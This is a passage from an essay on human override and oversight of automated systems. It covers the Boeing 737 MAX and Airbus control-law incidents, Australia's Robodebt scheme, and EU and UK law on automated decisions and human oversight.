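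Just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. By then regulators had ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond to unwanted stabiliser movement, though without formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. This crew did use the cutout switches.

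| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser setting afterwards (4 is neutral, lower is nose-down) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS runs for nine seconds | 2.1, down from 4.6 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS starts again; captain cuts it short with nine seconds of nose-up trim | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, without effect | 2.3 |
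| 05:43:11 | Crew has reconnected the motor and trims briefly nose up | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS runs for five seconds | 1.0 |

The switches worked, but they left the stabiliser badly out of position. They also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches had cut off only the automatic commands, but on the MAX either switch cut off the pilots' electric trim as well.

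The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported within seconds that it wasn't working. The faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air presses on the stabiliser, and pulling back on the column adds to the load. Letting go of the column would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The bad sensor was partly responsible, because it had corrupted the speed data and the automatic throttle had stopped receiving valid commands. The pilots received no explicit alert that this had happened.

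For two and a half minutes the pilots pulled back on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The captain said, "Pitch is not enough," and then, "Put them up." Investigators heard a click on the cockpit recording that sounded like the cutout switches going back on. Reconnecting the trim motor was the only quick way to raise the nose, but it also reconnected MCAS, and the crew used the trim only briefly. The aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots, six minutes after take-off, and all 157 people on board died.

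The American investigators, the NTSB, put more of the responsibility on the crew. They said Boeing had sent all MAX operators information about MCAS four months earlier. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, they argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had noted in its emergency instructions that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting off the trim motor. A crew that did this thoroughly and pulled back the throttles would probably have landed.

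But the pilots had to do the steps in the right order within 38 seconds of the first activation, with a stall warning shaking the captain's column and instruments that contradicted each other. The first officer had 361 total flying hours. This crew had been told much more than the Lion Air crew but lacked the practice that would have made the override dependable.

Still, one of the three crews that faced this fault landed safely because it had the cutout switches. If Boeing had removed them as a merely nominal control, that crew would have had only the thumb switch, which did not save the next crew. Making the override easier to use was the better repair, and Boeing eventually did this. According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

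### Who answered for the crashes

At first, much of the blame went to the pilots. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that crews had not "completely" followed procedures in some cases. A month later Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transport committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Elish describes this pattern, in which blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

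After the Lion Air crash, the FAA relied on instructions telling pilots how to override the MAX's software, and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency could have grounded the aircraft then, but it judged that the instructions would limit the risk until the new software was ready. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide only after the second crash, three months later, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

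Blaming the pilots became much harder once investigators had data showing that the Ethiopian crew had used the cutout switches. Prosecutors turned to Boeing and charged one individual, Mark Forkner, formerly the MAX's chief technical pilot. They accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, so that the agency left it out of the training requirements. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to the system and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after less than two hours.

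In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement worth about $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal fine and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. As with Cruise, the charge concerned what the company had told its regulator, and nobody prosecuted Boeing for connecting MCAS to a single sensor.

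The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, as the families' lawyer recounts in Reason (2026). In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. It could then have taken the company to trial, but in 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement. That agreement required Boeing to pay $1.1 billion and take remedial measures, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

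Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he wrote that the agreement did not provide "the necessary accountability" to keep air travellers safe. He held that he could not block the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. The Justice Department had warned that a jury might spare Boeing further punishment (Fortune, 2025). The families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had respected their rights in reaching the 2025 deal, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The government can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

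Most families settled their civil claims on undisclosed terms. In 2026, Chicago juries decided two cases from the Ethiopian crash, awarding $49.5 million to one family in May and $29 million to another in August. The lawyer in the second case said his client, Naoise Connolly Ryan, wanted justice from a jury and would not accept money directly from Boeing, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). But Boeing had accepted liability for that crash in 2021, so the jurors decided only how much it should pay.

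Boeing has therefore paid billions without any court trying it for its design decisions. Still, liability fell on the manufacturer even though the aircraft kept its pilots and their override controls. It is less clear whether that liability made Boeing more careful. Boeing had to fix MCAS because regulators wouldn't let the MAX fly until it did. A fine, compensation and three years under threat of prosecution did not get the company to build the compliance programme it had promised.

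### What Airbus stops a pilot from doing

Airbus deliberately limits the pilot's authority. In its airliners since the A320 of the 1980s, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers translate that movement into commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, which Airbus calls normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within fixed limits. On an A330, the pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose beyond 30 degrees or lower it beyond 15. With the flaps in, the computers also keep the load on the airframe between minus 1 and plus 2.5 times the force of gravity, and they keep the angle of attack below the point where the wing would stall.

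These limits help most when a pilot has no time to be careful. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and climb nearly as steeply as the aircraft can, without stalling it or overloading the wings. A pilot without such protection has to find the steepest safe climb by feel. The usual objection to the limits is that they could stop a pilot from overstressing the aircraft in an emergency where that might sensibly be done to save it, but such emergencies have been far rarer than cases where pilots stalled or lost control of sound aircraft.

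The computers withdraw these protections when their data become unreliable. After certain failures the aircraft changes to alternate law, which keeps the load limit but loses the firm protection against stalling. After more serious failures it changes to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick. The pilots regain full authority, but only once something has failed and often with little practice in using it, which is the irony Bainbridge described. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft changed to alternate law, and one of the pilots held the nose up until the wing stalled. He kept pulling back on the stick for most of the descent, and the crash killed 228 people.

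### Qantas Flight 72

The limits can also act when they shouldn't. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers. One of the three units that supplied its computers with air and motion data began producing brief, false spikes. Two minutes later, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, although it was in no danger of stalling.

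The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft didn't respond. FlightGlobal reports that the command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 people seriously. Once the false command ended, the aircraft responded to the stick and the captain levelled off 650 feet lower. Nearly three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently. The crew couldn't rule out a third dive, so they declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first.

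The aircraft had three data units, and two were working correctly, so one bad source should not have mattered. The computers compared the readings, and when one jumped, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds before returning to live data. If another spike arrived just as that pause ended, they could accept it as real. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that spikes 1.2 seconds apart defeated an otherwise very effective algorithm. This had happened once in more than 28 million flight hours. Australian Aviation reports that Airbus redesigned the algorithm, although the investigators never established what made the data unit fail.

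For those two seconds the captain had less power than the Lion Air captain, who could at least interrupt MCAS with a thumb switch. Nobody could plausibly say that he should have prevented the dive, so the equipment was plainly at fault, and the manufacturer corrected it. This is some of the better evidence that removing an override makes responsibility clearer. But everyone on board survived partly because Airbus had left the pilots most of their authority, so they could still level the aircraft, fly it by hand and decide to land early. If Airbus had removed their override entirely, the passengers would have depended on the same computers that had caused the dive and thrown them against the ceiling.

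A limit of this kind is reasonable where engineers have tested the whole range inside it and know that going outside is nearly always a mistake. The computers must also correctly detect whether the aircraft is inside the range. The Qantas aircraft was well inside it, but the protection acted because incorrect data indicated that it was outside.

In 2014 a Lufthansa A321 had a longer-lasting version of this problem after taking off from Bilbao. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at the same value, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third, and the aircraft descended about 4,000 feet against the pilots' commands. After speaking to the airline's engineers, the crew switched off one of the data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law and let them fly it normally. European regulators soon told other Airbus crews how to do the same. Pilots needed a way to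 remove the limit when the computers did not, and this crew could use the override well because they had time to ask for advice.

### What independent investigators add

Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed it takes part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, and both Indonesia's KNKT and Ethiopia's EAIB state that they do not assign blame or liability. This makes it easier to name many causes, including some that a court deciding who should pay would have no reason to examine. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). It addressed recommendations to Boeing, the FAA, the airline, the airline's maintenance company, the workshop that had supplied the sensor, and Indonesia's air traffic service and regulator.

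Crash investigators can have interests in what they find. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and its investigators mostly blamed Boeing. They attributed the sensor failure to electrical faults in the aircraft, while the NTSB concluded that something had knocked off the sensor's vane, most likely a bird. The Ethiopians left the American comments out of their final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. French investigators did the same, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The Americans have interests too, because Boeing is one of their country's largest exporters. But because several countries had access to the evidence, an outsider can read both versions and compare them with the flight data.

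Investigators are also slow. KNKT published its final report a year after the Lion Air crash and more than seven months after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Investigators can recommend a grounding but can't order one, so they can't replace a regulator willing to use stop control early.

Crash investigators' greatest advantage over the officials who dealt with Cruise is that they don't depend on the manufacturer for the recording. Ethiopian investigators recovered the flight recorders from the crash site the day after the accident and took them to a French government laboratory near Paris. French specialists extracted the data under Ethiopian authority, with Boeing and the American and European regulators taking part. Boeing therefore couldn't choose which parts of the recording to show, though it could still dispute what the data meant.

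## Robodebt, where human checks were taken out of debt collection

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency stopped using officers to check most suspected overpayments and let software raise the debts instead. This went further than Boeing or Airbus, which disagreed about how much power to leave with pilots but both kept them. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Because no officer signed off each debt, nobody on the front line could take the blame. According to the argument for removing human overrides, the blame should then have fallen on the people who designed and ran the scheme.

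### What officers used to check

In Australia, income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, and for more than 30 years the government has compared those reports with other agencies' records. A mismatch with tax data doesn't prove an overpayment, because the tax office's figure is a total that doesn't show when the person earned the money.

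Before 2015 an officer had to find out how much a recipient had earned each fortnight. The officer read the file, talked to the recipient and could use legal powers to get pay details from employers. If all this failed, the officer might divide the recipient's total income evenly across the fortnights, a method called averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), averaging apparently produced few overestimates and few if any complaints when officers used it this way.

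Officers reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. In 2014 the department thought it could review about 30,000, but the tax data for a single year had flagged 260,000 people. It also counted 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three earlier years, which would have taken its officers nearly 29 years to clear. One manager estimated that a quicker method would save almost A$1 billion over four years.

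Under the new method, the software compared the two sets of figures and directed the recipient to explain any difference online. If the recipient didn't reply or didn't explain the difference, the software averaged the employer's figure and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department wanted to complete most cases without involving its staff.

### How averaging produced false debts

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She reports everything correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year, and the software divides this by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

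| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights, working | Last 13 fortnights, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the penalty raises it to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error doesn't reduce the debt.

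If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have divided A$26,000 by 13 fortnights and found no debt. The dates weren't always accurate, though, and even when they were, a casual worker's pay could vary from one fortnight to the next. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits don't have steady pay.

The department had some warning of this from its own figures. An analysis in December 2014 found that averaging increased debts by 13%. A later pilot suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

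*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Over the scheme's four years and four months, an average of about 100,000 people a year had unlawful debts raised against them, five times the number of files that officers used to review each year. The number of notices rose by more than this, because some people who received a letter supplied their own figures, so the software never averaged their income.

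### How recipients became the checkers

The people accused of owing money now had to do the officers' job. They had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them at the time to keep proof. Unlike the officers, they had no power to demand records from an employer. In November 2014, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, described the idea as placing "the onus on the individual customer to either accept or challenge the debt".

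Recipients now had, in effect, an override, since they could stop a false debt by producing the right evidence. It was an override in name only for anyone who had lost their payslips or didn't understand the letter. But the government could still use recipients' failure to produce evidence as an excuse for the result, like the office manager's signature on a false claim. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, again questioned the legality of averaging in 2018, officials replied that they used it only where the customer had not taken the opportunity to provide information.

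The remaining officers could do little to help. In January 2017 a whistle-blower said that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. The department dismissed the claims as incorrect, although it had recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check.

Staff who developed the scheme had expected appeals to correct mistakes. But an appeal helps only someone who realises that the debt is wrong and has the energy to fight it, and a legal right to human review has the same weakness if people must ask for it. The department gave people on benefits only 28 days to arrange repayment before it began deducting money from their payments. It could also take money from former recipients' tax refunds or bank accounts, and its systems automatically generated most of the orders to do so.

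Some people appealed, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The scheme continued anyway, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. A tribunal ruling could cancel one person's debt while the software kept producing others by the same method. Appeals can correct a faulty rule only if someone who can change it has to act on the results. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that important first-level rulings be published and brought to the attention of the officials in charge.

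### Warnings that changed nothing

In November 2014, before the scheme existed, policy staff at Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. They added that the government couldn't let such debts reach a tribunal, and that the plan might discourage people from appealing. In December, a department lawyer gave a similar but more cautious opinion. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations about putting the plan forward without testing.

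In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. The paper that went to a Cabinet committee the next month didn't mention averaging. It said that officials would assess income the same way as before and that no legislation was needed. Social Services had dropped its objection because Human Services had assured it that averaging would not be used. Social Services failed to check whether this was true.

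By early 2017 the press, welfare groups and the department's staff were complaining about the scheme. The Ombudsman investigated, but Social Services misled his office about the earlier legal advice, and in April he concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. It ran for another two and a half years. The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method broke the law.

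Robodebt had many critics, but nobody had both the knowledge and the power to stop it. Front-line staff could see the errors but had no authority over the scheme. Ministers had that authority, but their 2016 briefings described record numbers of reviews and left out the staff's concerns.

### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission examined ministers and officials in public and published its report in July 2023. It found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry" into why the need for legislation no longer appeared in the plan. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from 2016, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. In a chapter sealed until 2026, it recommended investigations by the federal police, the anti-corruption commission and other bodies, all of which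 have since finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

The anti-corruption commission received six names and at first decided not to investigate any of them. It reversed that decision after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In its March 2026 report, it found corrupt conduct by two of the six, both of whom had retired. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

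Neither will face trial on the commission's evidence. The commission's power to compel answers got officials to explain themselves, but it also made them harder to punish, because prosecutors can't use key admissions made in its hearings. The commission judged the remaining evidence too weak. ACOSS (2026), the national council of welfare organisations, called the findings devastating for victims.

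The same report cleared Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, of corruption. Its reasons were that Morrison's proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget, that ministers had little time for each, and that they had to trust a checklist officials had prepared. An early draft of that checklist had said no legislation was needed, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a Human Services lawyer about it.

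Critics of nominal oversight defend safety drivers and office managers in much the same way, but here the defence protected the person at the top. Morrison approved something he had too little time to examine. The Royal Commission answered that he already had the information he needed, because he had signed the February document saying that the law might have to change. That seems a fair criticism of a minister, even if it does not prove dishonesty. The two bodies also applied different tests, and the anti-corruption commission itself agreed that there had been "serious maladministration".

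The public service held separate inquiries into 16 current and former officials. The New Daily (2024) quotes the conclusion that they had "lost their objectivity" in pursuit of an operational goal. The inquiries found that Renée Leon, who took over Human Services in 2017, breached the rules 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. She had left the public service in 2020. The Royal Commission had recommended amending the law to make clear that former agency heads could face such inquiries and a formal declaration against them.

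The government has paid far more than any individual. It refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts, then paid another A$112 million to settle a class action in 2021. The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and harmful, or was recklessly indifferent to both. The government settled that claim too, and in June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

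About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement. Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on whether they had repaid more than they owed, or ask for an individual assessment. If the debts helped cause someone's death, that person's partner and close relatives can claim for psychiatric illness they suffered as a result. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, says fixed payments should arrive by March 2027 and individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028.

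The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Taxpayers bear the cost, and most of it came due after the people who designed the scheme had moved to other jobs. When the scheme ended in 2019, Morrison was prime minister and Campbell was running Social Services. Liability of this kind compensates victims, but it gave officials in 2015 little reason to take care.

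Removing the officers prevented one injustice, since no junior employee stood trial for debts that a computer had raised, but it didn't concentrate responsibility. Two departments, their lawyers and a series of ministers could each blame someone else, and it took a royal commission with access to their emails to establish who had known what.

### Whether officers would have applied the same rule

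Someone who favours automation could reply that the fault lay in the rule. Averaging alone was an unlawful basis for a debt whether a person or a computer did the calculation, and officers ordered to use it would have raised false debts too. The scheme's history gives this some support, since its first stage was manual, as the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* records, and officers had used averaging for decades.

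But the department adopted the averaging rule largely because it wanted to do without the officers. The software had only the employer's total, and finding the fortnightly figures took an officer's time. The document Morrison signed linked averaging with the move online, and together they would make 866,857 reviews possible. Officers who had used averaging as a last resort had first looked for evidence that would make it unnecessary.

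Even officers who obeyed a bad rule would have done less harm, because they worked slowly. At 20,000 files a year, they would have handled about 87,000 over the life of the scheme. If every file had led to a false debt, that would still have been about a fifth of the 433,000 victims. Crootof and colleagues list slowing a process down as one role of a human in the loop, and here it would have limited the damage while complaints and tribunal rulings accumulated. The department could have hired more officers, but the cost would have reduced the savings that made the plan attractive.

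Not every debt needs an officer. With accurate pay data for each fortnight, software could compare a person's pay with the income they reported for that fortnight and leave unclear cases to officers. The department was expecting a new payroll reporting system in 2016 and described its plan as a way to clear up old records before then, but those were the records for which it lacked fortnightly figures.

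The anti-corruption commission thinks that competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet decision would very likely have stopped the scheme in its original form. A lawyer with a week to read one proposal is much better placed to catch an unlawful rule than an officer looking at one debt. The Royal Commission recommended this kind of check, along with a body to audit automated decisions, which is close to the institutional oversight that Green proposes. It also recommended that Cabinet ministers receive, with any plan, the legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. In 2015, the whole committee would then have received the Social Services lawyer's warning.

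## Laws that depend on whether a person took part in a decision

European data protection law has a special rule for decisions that software makes alone. It would have treated Robodebt differently before and after the officers left, because an officer's involvement would have kept a debt outside that rule. An organisation that wants to avoid the rule therefore has a reason to keep a reviewer, even one who approves everything. If it openly removed the reviewer, the people it makes decisions about would gain legal rights, which is a point in favour of removal. Courts and legislatures have since found ways to give people those rights while the reviewer stays.

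### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or job application can qualify. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

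Suppose a bank's software scores 1,000 loan applicants a day, and the bank lends to everyone who scores above 600. If the software sends out the refusals itself, Article 22 applies. If a clerk first clicks "confirm" on all 1,000 decisions, she has less than half a minute for each in an eight-hour day and will probably confirm them all. On a literal reading of "solely", the refused applicants then get none of Article 22's safeguards, even though the bank has refused the same people.

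Critics worried early on that humans would merely rubber-stamp the software's output, as Laux (2023) recounts in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But such guidance doesn't bind judges, and two important rulings on whether a token reviewer keeps a decision outside Article 22 came only in 2023.

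### SCHUFA and the Uber drivers

SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had assessed her. It told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

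In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to an applicant with a low score. The EU judges worried that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Maurice Chiodo and colleagues, describes the ruling as a finding that SCHUFA broke the law, but the Court left German judges to decide whether a national law had authorised the scoring.

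In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its risk staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that some of the decisions were automated, because Uber hadn't shown what its staff did or what they were qualified to judge, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side. It considered the human part little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied and Uber had to explain those decisions.

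The Court of Justice looked at how closely the outcome followed the score, while the Amsterdam judges examined the reviewers' work and expected Uber to supply the evidence. The Amsterdam approach seems better at detecting a nominal override. In Spain, for example, the police followed the advice of VioGén, software that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. They may have deferred to it blindly, or it may usually have been right, and only examining how they worked could show which. The weakness of both rulings is that someone has to sue first, and an applicant who receives a refusal signed by a clerk has little reason to suspect that the clerk never read the file.

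### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain has since put the courts' idea into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The only factor that anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider is how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 22A*). The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count.

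Under the same Act, an organisation no longer has to fit most of its significant decisions into one of the three exceptions before automating them. It can automate them as long as it tells people, lets them make representations, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The bank in the example would therefore gain little from having its clerk, since her clicks no longer keep it outside the rules and the rules are easier to comply with.

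If the case for removing nominal overrides is right, this is a sensible trade-off. However, it depends heavily on people recognising and contesting wrong decisions, as Robodebt's appeals did.

The EU has not yet agreed to change Article 22. The European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early text from the Council, which represents the member states, because the text appeared to drop this change. The Council settled its position on the package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027, according to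 KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two must then agree on a text.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, a category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. A bank couldn't escape this duty by adding a clerk to its credit decisions or removing one.

The Act divides the work of human oversight between two companies. The developer, which it calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must build in the means to do so where technically feasible. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, and to bring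 the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control.

As written, this covers most of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. Laux complained that the draft gave little idea of what makes oversight effective or what qualifications an overseer should have. The final text still leaves much of this to technical standards. He thought the deployer's duty for a fully automated system might shrink to having somebody who can press stop, which he called a very thin requirement. He wanted developers to take on some of the oversight where their systems keep changing after release, because the deployer's staff can't be expected to keep up.

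A duty to allow overrides can also make a good system worse. The Parliament wanted an exception for human interference that would increase the risk or harm performance, but the final Act doesn't include it. Laux thought a design in which the computer can overrule the human, like Airbus's limits on pilots, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, though it might be acceptable for some steps in a chain of decisions. Separate aviation law governs aircraft, but developers of other high-risk systems could face this difficulty.

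No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation adopted that July postponed it. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### How to tell whether oversight works

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, doubts that adding a human reviewer achieves much by itself. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* warns that a reviewer can create a false sense of security, make a defective system look legitimate, discourage proper testing and end up as a scapegoat.

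One of its examples comes from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules allowed advisers to change a person's group, but in practice advisers were overworked and had little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

More time and training would have helped them, but perhaps not enough. The EDPS also cites experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and tended to put their employer's interests first. A reviewer who works for the bank may therefore understand the software well and still not protect the applicant.

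The most useful remedy is probably one from airport security, where software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. This keeps screeners alert and records how many fakes they miss. An employer could test the office manager who approves expense claims in the same way. If it planted four false claims and she approved all four, it would know that her override was nominal before a real fraud got through. The EDPS also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, and that organisations treat a decision as automated by default where staff rely heavily on the software's advice.

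Laux takes his remedies from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and separate powers because they assume that officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and he thinks institutions should assume the same of overseers. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it is final, such as a doctor using diagnostic software, from people who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal panels. Either group can fail through lack of skill or through bad incentives. He proposes six principles:

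- Organisations should justify using the system, and back up their claims about oversight with evidence.
- Auditors should rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the companies that pay them.
- Groups should take important decisions.
- No oversight body should have so much power that others can't check it.
- People should be able to challenge failures of oversight through appeals and the courts.
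- The public should be able to see how the oversight works and how well it performs.

Some of these conflict, as Laux admits, because an auditor who is rotated often has less time to learn how a system works. Groups don't always decide better than individuals. Under the AI Act, two qualified people must generally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Laux thinks two people are nearly always too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, though requiring two may make corruption harder.

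Laux's principles are theoretical and mainly meant for public bodies, and he does not test them. But the call for published results fits well with the planted errors. If the bank had to publish how many planted errors its clerk caught, applicants and regulators could see, without going to court, that her review was a formality. The bank could then fix the review or admit that its decisions were automated. Laux says that distrust of overseers is not a reason to end human control.

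### Two liability rules that leave the controls in place

The EU's new product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect kills or injures someone, damages their property or destroys their private data, the manufacturer must pay even if it wasn't negligent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

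The directive also keeps a manufacturer's liability to the victim unchanged when an overseer or other third party contributed to the harm through an act or omission. In the Miami Autopilot case, the driver's share of the fault greatly reduced the compensatory damages that Tesla owed. Under the directive, victims of a similar crash could claim full compensation from the carmaker if its software was defective, and the carmaker would have to try to recover the driver's share from him. It could therefore gain much less from blaming the driver, even though he would still be able to brake. But a victim's own fault can still reduce the award, so an injured overseer has less protection than a bystander.

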